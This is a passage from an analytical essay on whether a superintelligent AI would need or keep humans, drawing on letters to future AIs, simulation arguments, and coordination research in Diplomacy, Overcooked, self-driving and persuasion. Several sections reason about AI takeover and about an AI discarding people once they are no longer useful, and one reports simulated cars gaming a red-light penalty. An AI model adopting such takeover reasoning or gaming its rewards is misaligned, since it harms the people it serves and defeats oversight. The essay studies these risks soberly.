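Records are also easier for that AI to use. It could put a copy on every probe it sent out and consult the copy when it met something strange. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement on AI fascination, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the probes might also meet aliens protected by their own superintelligence, and that some of the aliens might want to buy a copy of Earth's records and run digital people in a zoo for their own purposes. They call this the most plausible story they know of in which humanity continues to live after superintelligence, though it would be debatable whether everyone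 had technically died, and they don't think the story is a happy one.

### Humans as midwives, trading partners and backups

The idea that machines would need people for something other than evidence is much older than computers. The English novelist Samuel Butler raised it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published on 13 June 1863 in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, and reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces*. Butler predicted that machines would become the dominant form of life and would treat people roughly as people treat horses and dogs. He expected them to be kind, since they would need us to feed them, repair them and build more of them, at least "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed".

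That last condition greatly weakens the argument. Butler noticed that machines were already helping to make other machines, and added that people had every reason to develop the process further. A new AI today would need people to mine ore, run power stations and make chips. That need would protect people only until robots could do the work, and the AI could build those robots in the meantime. Butler did not find the dependence reassuring, and his letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine.

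Some economists make a related argument about trade, based on the principle of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can make 100 chips or 100 cables in an hour, and a person can make one chip or ten cables. The AI is better at both, but if it buys the person's ten cables for five chips, both end up with more than they could have made alone. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, objects that an AI could remove its human trading partners and replace them with better ones. In the example, the land and energy that support the person might run a second AI that makes 100 cables an hour.

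The survey uses British working horses to illustrate the problem. They peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924, as the combustion engine replaced them. The economic historian Gregory Clark observed that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed. Trade with an AI might leave people in the same position even if the AI never attacked anyone.

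The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge suggested that an AI might still need people even if it had better workers. He told the economist James Miller, who was interviewing him for a book, that if all the machines disappeared, people would build their way up to superintelligence again because that is in our nature. People would therefore be a kind of backup. He also compared life to a computer program whose parts call on one another in so many places that it is hard to remove one dependency without breaking something else. An AI might get rid of people and only then discover that some part of its world relied on them.

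The backup idea has an advantage over the argument from evidence, because an archive can't rebuild a chip factory. That would take a large society with schools, mines and power stations. The online essayist A. Nobody describes a similar role, in which humans survive as caretakers and as an AI's last line of defence. A software fault or magnetic storm that disabled every computer would leave people alive.

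Yet people are a poor backup for any particular AI. If the gold-collecting AI disappeared and humans built another, the new one would probably not care about gold. Humans might also build a rival while the first AI was still running. An AI that feared a single failure could disable all its running copies could store dormant ones on different kinds of hardware, some of them far from Earth, and these would still have its goals when restarted. Vinge's point about hidden dependencies is harder to dismiss, because an AI can't list the dependencies it doesn't know about. But it is mainly a reason to be careful for a while, and an AI could test whether it still needed people by gradually handing their jobs to machines.

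Needing humans would not guarantee that an AI treated them well either. In Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a malevolent superintelligence called the Blight needs intelligent creatures and uses them as puppets.

### Letters to future AIs

Turchin (2017) wrote *Message to any future AI* for what he calls a Young AI, one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He offers around 40 reasons for sparing humanity. Some are practical, such as using humans as workers or in simulations that might explain why nobody has seen aliens yet. Many others resemble Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is so large. For example, the AI might be living in a simulation designed to test whether it is kind, so a little kindness would be a worthwhile precaution.

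The letter depends on the AI losing very little by accepting this. Turchin proposes that it use one millionth of its resources on people. For an AI that controlled a galaxy, he calculates, that would be the energy of 100,000 stars. He also argues that human atoms are worth almost nothing to an AI, which is true if the AI wants them only as raw material. Everyone's bodies together weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. But an AI that let people live would mainly be giving up the planet they live on and risking their interference, whatever their atoms are worth.

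Rolf Nelson tried this before Turchin. In 2007 he promised that a friendly AI, if people ever built one, would simulate hostile AIs and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real hostile AI would then have to wonder whether it was in a simulation. Turchin points out that the threat fails if the AI doesn't believe a friendly AI will ever exist. The artist George Widener makes complex pictures out of digits that he thinks only a future AI could solve. He hopes it will find people entertaining enough to keep.

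In 2023, Miller wrote another letter with Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller. *Epistle to the successors* introduces a reworked version of it and says that such arguments could at least get into the training data of future AIs. Chakrabarti (2025) updated the letter again, though he admits the attempt is probably quixotic. His version includes the argument from evidence, that humans are a real example of an advanced species produced by evolution and an AI might one day meet others. It adds that an AI planning to turn planets into computers will know much more later, and might then discover a reason to want living people. Destroying them would remove that option, and bringing them back might take more resources than leaving them alone.

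Chakrabarti also asks an AI determined to replace humanity to make sure it could restore the Earth afterwards. This comes close to conceding that records would be enough for an AI that only wants to keep its options open, since an archive good enough to restore everyone would preserve most of the option value without the planet. A reply to the 2023 letter *An appeal to AI superintelligence* accepts some of the reasons for preserving people, but only as reasons to keep far fewer people than are alive now.

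Chakrabarti also suggests that human thinking might usefully complement an AI's. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this idea in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*. They write that a chess program with a human partner plays better than a human alone but worse than the program alone. They add that an AI that wanted varied advice could design many kinds of AI mind, which would be more diverse than people and use less energy.

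Whether any letter could work depends on when an AI reads it. A superintelligence would presumably have thought of every argument in it already. A letter has the best chance earlier, with Turchin's Young AI, which might be strong enough to do damage but not yet wise enough to see what it could lose. Letters could also influence a language model during pretraining, more through repetition than through logic. But a model that has read many appeals to its self-interest may learn to think of people's survival as something to calculate. Turchin worries about the same problem in existing writing on AI safety, which a young AI could read literally as advice to deceive its owners and take over the world.

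### What a simulation would miss

Almost every reply so far assumes that an AI could replace living people with records and simulations. Tom Dekan argues in *AI Needs Us?* that this assumption is probably wrong, at least for an AI that wants to learn as much as possible. If it is wrong, the practical case for keeping people is much stronger.

His first reason comes from *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that reproduces some data. Dekan suspects that a human life, like a series of coin tosses, has no complete description much shorter than itself. His second reason is *computational irreducibility*, Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to let them run. So even an AI with a perfect theory of human beings might have to wait to see what they do.

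Chaos makes this worse. Dekan uses the example of billiard balls, where small errors grow with every collision. If each collision multiplied an error by ten, an error of a billionth of a degree in the first ball's direction would become a whole degree after nine collisions. He writes that predicting the ninth collision on a real table requires including the gravitational pull of a person standing beside it. The physicist Michael Berry calculated that predicting the 56th would require including every elementary particle in the universe.

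These arguments concern predicting exactly what particular people will do, whereas an AI that wants to understand aliens needs to know the range of things a civilisation can do. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a given day ten years from now, but climate scientists can say how often it rains there in April. Similarly, a simulated civilisation that drifted away from real history would still be an example of what such a civilisation can do, and a thousand of them would show the range of outcomes better than the single real one. Incompressible detail can also be worthless. One reader of Dekan's essay objected that an AI could learn new digits of π forever, but that this is no reason to devote a planet to them.

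Dekan's reply to the use of rough statistical models is stronger. Complex systems often depend on rare events, such as an invention or a cultural shift, and a model fitted to ordinary behaviour may leave them out. Simulations can fail in a similar way. If they overlook some detail of brain chemistry that affects how people behave in a crisis, the simulated people will behave wrongly, and the AI can't notice this unless it has real people to compare them with. Another reader agreed that an AI would need real humans to calibrate its simulations, but added that it would no longer need them once the simulations had passed that comparison.

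How long that takes depends partly on how much detail matters. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite two estimates of the brain's computing capacity, 10^14 operations per second from the roboticist Hans Moravec and 10^17 from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. At 10^12 operations per joule, roughly the efficiency of good AI chips today, running one brain would take between 100 and 100,000 watts. The sunlight that reaches Earth amounts to about 22 million watts per living person. Observing people on a whole living planet would therefore use less power than simulating them on today's chips only if each simulated person needed more than 2 × 10^19 operations per second, over 200 times Bostrom's estimate. A simulation that must follow individual molecules could need far more than that.

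An AI could, however, keep living people with fewer resources than a planet requires. A human body uses about 100 watts, so if crops turned 1% of the light they received into food, lamps could feed a person on about 10,000 watts. By Bostrom's estimate, a simulation would need more power than that, at least until chips became ten times more efficient. The harder people are to simulate, the better this option looks. An AI that needed living people to check its models could keep a few thousand in an enclosed habitat, and it could run several habitats under different conditions to see which rare events occurred.

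An AI that needed whole societies could build those too. The reader who brought up calibration imagined thousands of planets where real people live under a sky that is fake beyond a certain distance. Dekan thinks even detailed simulations would raise a moral problem, because simulated people accurate enough to be useful might be conscious, and switching them off would then kill them. The novelist Iain M. Banks called this the Simming Problem. It would trouble an AI that cared about its subjects, but it would give the gold-collecting AI no reason to keep a simulation running or to tell the people on its planets that the sky was fake.

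## When success requires a model of people

An AI that never expected to meet aliens could still need to understand people, because its success may depend on their choices. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another, can show fairly exactly when this happens.

### Games that need no model

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or Go, one player's gain is the other's loss. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite game of this kind, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result no matter what the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time, and nobody can beat it in the long run. Two strategies are in *equilibrium* when neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. Self-play searches for equilibrium strategies, which is why AlphaGo Zero could ignore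 human players.

A model of the opponent can still help a player win more. Suppose someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A player who chooses at random breaks even against them. A player who knows their habit and always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for a net gain of one win every four rounds. But a chess program that already wins almost every game against people has little to gain from modeling them.

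The guarantee also covers only a true equilibrium strategy. Programs that learn by self-play approximate one, and a weakness like KataGo's can remain.

### Left or right

Now suppose two drivers approach each other on a road with no markings. Each can keep to their own left or their own right. If they choose the same side, they pass safely and each gains a point. If they choose differently, they crash and each loses a point. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver keeps right. Then

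value of keeping right = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, and

value of keeping left = (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*.

Keeping right is better whenever *p*, the probability that an oncoming driver keeps right, is more than a half. Everyone keeping right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone keeping left. The two are equally good, so the rules of the game don't determine which one to expect, a problem game theorists call *equilibrium selection*. The better side depends entirely on what other drivers do, which is why France and Japan can drive on different sides without either being wrong.

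A system that learned by driving among copies of itself would settle on one side of the road by chance and never crash. In a country that used the other side, it would crash into oncoming cars. More practice against copies wouldn't help, because it already drives perfectly among them. It could learn which side to use by watching traffic for a minute, but not by thinking about the rules, however long it thought.

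Most cooperation involves many conventions. If a task depended on 20 independent conventions with two options each, a system that chose at random would match people on all 20 about once in a million attempts (1 in 2^20). This is an extreme case, because matching most of the conventions may be enough and many conventions have practical reasons behind them.

### Diplomacy

Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. A unit can support another unit's attack, even another player's, but the support order has to match the attack exactly. Only one player can win outright, but it is very hard to get far without allies. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves.

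*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained by self-play without human data. The team first tested it on a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which is zero-sum. Top players could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the games that counted, but it still averaged 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. Its strategy wasn't close to a perfect equilibrium, since an opponent trained solely to beat it won more than 85% of the time.

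In the seven-player game, DORA did much worse. The team played one copy of a program against six copies of another, so a program as good as its rivals would score one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier program, had learned from human games.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single program |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA, trained again from a different random start | 7.5% |
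| DORA, trained again from a different random start | DORA | 3.2% |
| A program that began from human games, then improved by self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| The same program | DORA | 3.2% |

Whichever program was in the minority usually lost badly. DORA also cooperated poorly with a second DORA trained by the same method, so the problem was not limited to playing with humans. Each training run had developed its own way of cooperating, and a newcomer who supported the wrong attack did not help the other players. The program that began from human games was the exception, because it played much better than SearchBot and its conventions were still close enough to SearchBot's for the two to cooperate.

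In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and a larger team kept self-play but tied it to human habits. They trained one network to imitate human games and called it the anchor. Their new program, Diplodocus, then learned by self-play to maximise

expected score − λ × (distance from the anchor's play).

The number λ sets how much human habit counts. The probability of a move is proportional to how often the anchor plays it, multiplied by *e* to the power of (its expected score ÷ λ). If people choose attack A 90% of the time and attack B 10%, but B's expected score is 0.05 higher, the formula predicts that a player will choose B about 15% of the time when λ is 0.1 and 94% when λ is 0.01. Diplodocus treated the other players as a mixture of types, some mostly following habit and some mostly calculating, but computed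 its own moves with a very low λ, so they depended mainly on expected score.

The team then ran a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people. The 62 people knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, the two best scores among everyone who played more than two games. DORA averaged 13%. The margins of error were about four percentage points, and the team says the results don't conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. Three expert players who reviewed the games without knowing who was who each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

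DORA's 13% is close to an even share, so a program with no knowledge of people was a mediocre player among them. It scored about half as much as Diplodocus.

Ordinary Diplomacy adds private negotiation before every turn. A program could hardly begin to negotiate with people without human data, because practising only with another program would not teach it English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which started from a language model pretrained on internet text and was trained further on 12.9 million messages from human games. Before each message, Cicero used the board and the conversations so far to predict what every player was likely to do, then planned moves for itself and a partner. The language model wrote a message to fit the plan, and other software filtered out messages that made no sense or revealed too much.

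In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who Meta says were anonymous to it. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

### Beating people and predicting them

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) found the same problem in a purely cooperative game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score by serving soup together. Programs that had trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies. When paired with a simple model of human play, they did significantly worse than programs that had trained with that model. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker. The programs trained with the human model did better mainly because they adapted to their partner's style of play.

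In chess, predicting people's moves is a different skill from beating them. In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues built Maia, a program with the same kind of network as AlphaZero, and trained it to predict the next move of human players at a given skill level. Maia did this better than Stockfish and Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, though both would easily beat it in a match. The stronger engines look for the best move, which people often don't play.

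A program that teaches chess has to predict which mistakes a beginner is likely to make, as Maia does, but a program that only has to win does not. Greater skill doesn't provide this ability and may even reduce it. In the Diplomacy experiments, programs trained without an anchor drifted further from human play as training continued.

### Cooperation without human data

Other researchers have found ways to cooperate with strangers that require no data about them. One is *other-play*, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020. In one example, two players choose among ten levers, nine worth 1 point and one worth 0.9, and score only if they pick the same one. Partners who have practised together will agree on one of the nine and score 1. But strangers who each pick one of the nine at random will match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. The sensible choice for them is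 the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out without having met.

Other-play teaches a program to reason like this by randomly swapping the labels of interchangeable things during training, so that it can't rely on a private code. Hu's team applied it to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The card colours are interchangeable, so a code such as "a hint about red means play your newest card" stops working when the labels change. Programs trained this way scored higher when playing with people than programs trained by ordinary self-play.

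But other-play can't help the two drivers choose a side of the road. Left and right are mirror images, so neither stands out, and the drivers can do better than chance only if they know which side people there use. Other-play only removes conventions that a program has invented for itself, so the program still has to learn the ones people have invented.

Training with varied partners is another substitute for human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained many agents by self-play and saved copies of each at different stages, from clumsy to skilled. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of the copies, a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. In a cooking game, this agent scored significantly higher with human partners than agents trained by self-play did. It also outscored an agent trained with a model of human players, and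 people strongly preferred it as a partner.

The Fictitious Co-Play result is good evidence that a system doesn't always need human data to work well with people, but it doesn't show that the system can do without any model of them. An agent that has met dozens of partners with different habits has to watch each new one and work out what they are doing, which is close to the advantage Carroll and colleagues found in human data. Fictitious Co-Play lets the agent learn about a particular person when it meets them, instead of learning about people in general beforehand.

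The agent's practice partners all had the same goal, though, because they had all trained to score as much as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a human player who dislikes onions and only picks up tomatoes. A Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored this preference, added onions to the same pot and produced worthless soup. People can differ in their goals as well as in how they pursue them, and practicing with a range of partners that all try to maximize the score doesn't prepare an agent for people with other goals.

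More variety in training may reduce the problem. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), researchers trained an agent on a deliberately diverse set of conventions and tested it with 25 people in one Overcooked kitchen. Of the four agents tested, only this one beat the 3.25 points that people averaged with an expert human partner, but the result barely reached statistical significance.

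### Driving

The most impressive result from training without human data is in driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Apple, describes a simulator called Gigaflow in which a single neural network controls up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians at once. In less than ten days, the network covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving.

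The team then tested the network on three established benchmarks, and it beat the best previous system on each, even though those systems were built specifically for their benchmarks. One benchmark uses street scenes recorded by Waymo, the robotaxi company. The network had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The team examined all of them and judged that the network was at fault in only five, which were also the only ones it could have avoided. Most of the others happened because simulated cars swerved into it or because the scene began with a collision already happening.

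The designers put many human driving conventions into the reward instead of the training data. They rewarded the network for staying centred in its lane and aligned with it, and penalised it for running red lights and stop signs. Its success therefore doesn't show that a system can learn to drive among people without knowing anything about them. One benchmark included places where people drive on the left and others where they drive on the right, and the network coped with both. This was probably because the team had mirrored some of its training maps and because the lanes on the map showed it where to drive, which is help that two drivers on an unmarked road don't have.

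The traffic in the Waymo scenes was also only partly human, because other cars followed the paths of recorded drivers but a simple rule controlled their speed. The test shows that the network could handle human routes and road layouts, but it is weaker evidence about whether human drivers would understand what the network was doing.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained cars with a reward that left the conventions out. The cars earned a point for reaching their destination, lost one for colliding or leaving the road, and got nothing for anything else. The team compared pure self-play with self-play anchored to a small amount of recorded human driving, much as Diplodocus was anchored to human games. They tested each car among replays of real human traffic.

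| Training | Collisions the car caused | All collisions | Left the road | Trips with none of these failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play cut the collisions the car caused by two thirds. An imitation system trained on the same half hour, without the 20 billion steps of self-play, caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes. Cars trained by self-play alone rushed, swerved and squeezed through narrow gaps, while cars anchored to the human data kept a greater distance and gave way. With self-play alone, 23.3% of the collisions the car caused involved a sudden change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% for the anchored cars.

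The last column shows less benefit from human data. The anchored cars completed almost exactly the same share of trips safely as the others, because they left the road more often. Knowledge of people made the cars better at dealing with people, but not better drivers overall. The recorded traffic couldn't react to them, so the experiment tested whether the cars fitted in with human habits but not how they would negotiate a junction with a live driver.

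A group in Estonia has since tried something like Gigaflow on a detailed map of Tartu, where they hope to run a real car. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen report that their two networks scored 30 and 29 on a benchmark where Gigaflow scored 93. The networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had far less practice, so this isn't a fair repeat of the experiment, but the mistakes are still informative. The designers penalised cars for crossing a line on the road at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, and some cars learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane.

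The Tartu cars had no reward for stopping at stop signs, because the map didn't distinguish those from signs that only require drivers to give way. In 62% of the 117 violations the researchers watched, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In another 24%, it gave way but stopped in the wrong place. The cars learned to give way through self-play because doing so prevents crashes, but stopping at an empty junction prevents none in a simulator, so they had no way to learn that people expect it.

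### Persuasion

In all these experiments, people are partners, rivals or traffic. People also control money and votes, which a system can use if it can change their minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research each. They moved opinion 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters.

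In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Neither had a detectable effect when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The effects in the opinion studies also faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

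The evidence suggests that the AI's lead came from writing more and faster than the debaters, rather than from understanding its listeners better. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. How persuasive a conversation was depended mostly on how many checkable claims it contained, and the number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. The researchers had also told the AI which strategy to use, based on earlier experiments on what persuades people.

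Even so, an AI that ties with elite debaters when it writes no faster than they do must have a good idea of which arguments people find convincing. It learned this from human writing, and an AI trained without any could not have held the conversation. So the study shows that knowledge of people already gives a system influence over them, but it provides little evidence about whether knowing more about a listener would increase that influence.

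### How long the need lasts

In the driving game, the best side to drive on depends on *p*, the probability that the other driver keeps right. Suppose people keep right and machines keep left. While people make up most of the traffic, a newcomer should keep right. Once machines are the majority, the newcomer should keep left, and people have to learn to keep left too. The Diplomacy results show the same reversal. DORA scored 11.0% at a table of programs with human habits, while a program with human habits scored only 1.1% at a table of DORAs.

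An AI system's reason to model people depends on how much of what it needs is subject to human decisions, not just on how many people are involved. One inspector who can shut down a factory matters to the system that runs it, even if the system controls every other worker and machine on the site. While people own the power stations, write the laws or can switch the system off, a system that can't predict them will do worse than one that can. If it could get everything it needed without anyone's help or permission, this reason to model people would disappear.

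An AI trying to take power from people would probably need to understand them until it had succeeded. The struggle would be roughly zero-sum, so if the AI could compute its equilibrium strategy, it might be able to ignore what its opponents are like. But nobody can list the possible moves in such a struggle, let alone compute the equilibrium. People could respond in ways the AI had never practised against, as opponents of the Go program KataGo did.

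An AI may need only fairly shallow knowledge of people. Diplodocus learned from records of moves, and Cornelisse's cars learned from half an hour of driving. Neither used anything about how people came to behave as they do. These experiments support an instrumental interest in how people act now, but much less an interest in human history or evolution. History might matter more for predicting rare events, such as a bank run or a revolt, because recent behaviour contains few examples of them, but no one has tested this.

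Nobody knows yet whether a capable system could learn what it needs to know about people by interacting with them, or must learn it from human data beforehand. To test this, researchers would need two systems of equal general ability, only one of them pretrained on human text, and would have each work with real people on an open-ended task such as running a business together. If the system without human text caught up after a few weeks of contact, human data would be helpful but not necessary. If it was still behind after years, human culture would contain something about people that contact alone doesn't teach quickly. Nobody can run this test yet, because nobody has built a generally capable AI without human text.

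Researchers could start studying the question of power now by simulating a market with human and machine traders and varying the share of goods that people own from all to almost none. Half the machines would have a good model of human behaviour and half would not. If the advantage of having the model shrank in step with people's share, the need to understand people would last only as long as their bargaining power. If the advantage remained when people owned almost nothing, knowledge of people would be useful for something other than dealing with them.

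## Whether machine concepts match human ones

A system can predict what people will do while using concepts quite different from theirs. Cars trained with half an hour of human driving data learned to give way, but nobody knows whether anything inside them corresponds to courtesy. Researchers who expect machine concepts to resemble ours usually point out that every learner faces the same world. Their opponents reply that the same world can be described in many ways, and that our concepts may depend heavily on our bodies and our history.

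### Why different minds might find the same ideas

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made an early argument for shared concepts in a 1985 essay, *Communication with Alien Intelligence*. He expected that people could talk to beings from another planet. He reasoned that any intelligence has limited time, space and materials, so it has to plan, and planning requires some way to represent objects, causes and goals. He also thought that some ideas are far simpler than anything else that does the same job, so a mind that searches for useful ideas will find those first.

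Marvin Minsky's best example was arithmetic. He and Daniel Bobrow had run thousands of the smallest possible computer programs. Most stopped at once or repeated themselves forever, and the few that did something more interesting mostly did a kind of counting. An alien would therefore probably discover counting long before it found a similar system that worked slightly differently.

Counting is a favourable case, because mathematics leaves little room for alternatives. The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a similar claim about everyday physical things, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. A wooden table contains more than 10^27 atoms, but almost nothing about individual atoms matters on the other side of the room, whereas the table's shape, weight, colour and position do. Anyone dealing with the table from a distance has reason to track these properties and ignore the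 rest. Wentworth conjectures that our words mostly refer to summaries like these, and that a wide variety of learners would arrive at the same ones.

The way babies learn words is some evidence that machines would share human concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is too few to pick out one meaning from all the logically possible ones, so babies must have a short list of candidates before they hear the word. But babies have similar brains and similar lives, so this is better evidence that humans share concepts with each other than that machines would share them.

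### Temperature in two languages

Wentworth and David Lorell turned part of the hypothesis into a theorem. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a *latent variable*, something a learner infers but doesn't observe directly. Bob's variable may be nothing like Alice's, but Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows the value of his could work out the value of hers.

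She has that guarantee if her variable, Λ, meets two conditions. The first is *mediation*, which means that Λ accounts for everything the two parts have in common:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).

Once she knows Λ, learning more about one part tells her nothing further about the other. The second is *redundancy*, which means that each part is enough to reveal Λ:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

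Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. Temperature comes very close to being one. In a sealed box of gas that has settled down, the two parts could be a cubic millimetre in the left corner and another in the right. Temperature almost satisfies redundancy because each part holds about 2.5 × 10^16 molecules at ordinary pressure, so the average energy of the molecules in either one gives the temperature to within a few millionths of a degree. It also almost satisfies mediation, since molecules collide so chaotically that, given the temperature, the exact motions in the left corner reveal practically nothing about those in the right.

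Suppose Bob has never heard of temperature, but has some variable of his own, *B*, that accounts for everything the two corners have in common. Once *B* is fixed, the corners are independent. Alice can still read a temperature from either corner, and the two readings always match. But two independent quantities can only match every time if neither of them varies. So once *B* is fixed, the temperature is fixed too, and anyone who knows *B* can calculate it.

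If Bob's variable is the average energy per molecule, *E*, it is easy to convert to temperature. For a gas of single atoms, *T* = 2*E*/3*k*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so an energy of 6.2 × 10^−21 joules means 300 kelvin, or about 27°C. Bob might instead remember the motion of every molecule in the left corner. That concept would be far bulkier, but the temperature could still be calculated from it.

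Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If a variable accounts for what the two parts have in common but can't be worked out from one part alone, then some possible Bob has a variable from which the first variable can't be worked out.

Real concepts are rarely this exact, but the theorem also has an approximate version. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two answers will nearly always agree unless the coin is almost fair. If every bias is equally likely, knowing the second batch leaves her with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with one bit for a blind guess. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows only the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

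The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two parts, and a superhuman learner would often predict better than we do. They need to agree only about those parts, though, so a machine with a far better theory of gases could still share our concept of temperature. Natural latents don't always exist. "Oak" may come close to being one, since a few oaks reveal most of what oaks have in common, but nobody has checked the conditions for most ordinary words. The theorem also shows that a translation exists without showing how to find it, which could be very difficult if Bob's variable consists of a trillion numbers.

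### The Platonic hypothesis

Researchers can test whether existing neural networks converge on the same concepts. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its *representation* of that input. The numbers in two networks don't correspond to each other, so researchers can't meaningfully compare them directly, but they can check whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

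In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared vision models with language models on Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten images that the vision model placed nearest to it, and for each caption, the ten captions that the language model placed nearest. The score is the average share of neighbours that an image's list and its caption's list have in common. Language models that were better at predicting text had neighbours that more closely matched those of the vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the ones that could do more tasks also resembled one another more closely.

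Huh and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind what we see. They suggest this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

For one idealised family of learners, they can also prove convergence. These learners practise telling which observations tend to occur together, and the similarity they assign to two observations *a* and *b* approaches, apart from a constant,

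log [P(*a* and *b*) ÷ (P(*a*) × P(*b*))].

Suppose lightning and thunder each occur in one hour out of 100, and they occur together in one hour out of 200. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in only one hour out of 10,000, so they coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance. A learner that watched a film of the weather would arrive at the same ratio as one that read a complete diary of it, and so at the same similarities between events.

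The proof assumes that the film and the diary each record every event in full. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and no picture can show that someone believes in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues found that longer, more detailed captions produced better matches, as we would expect if missing detail weakens the match.

The match is still small. The best score was 0.16 out of 1, so an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours with 1,024 pairs, the number in a later repeat of the test. A language model and a vision model therefore share far more neighbours than chance would give, but most of their neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real disagreement.

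### The Aristotelian reply

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the analysis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* because they suspected that larger networks scored higher partly for statistical reasons. If a network uses thousands of numbers to represent each input and researchers test it on only about a thousand inputs, it will resemble other networks to some extent by chance. Depth can also raise the score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 32-layer network and a 24-layer network have 768 pairs of layers, any of which could match well by chance.

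Gröger and colleagues estimated the luck by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, then repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers. They did this many times and found the score *c* that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded. The corrected score is

(original score − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*),

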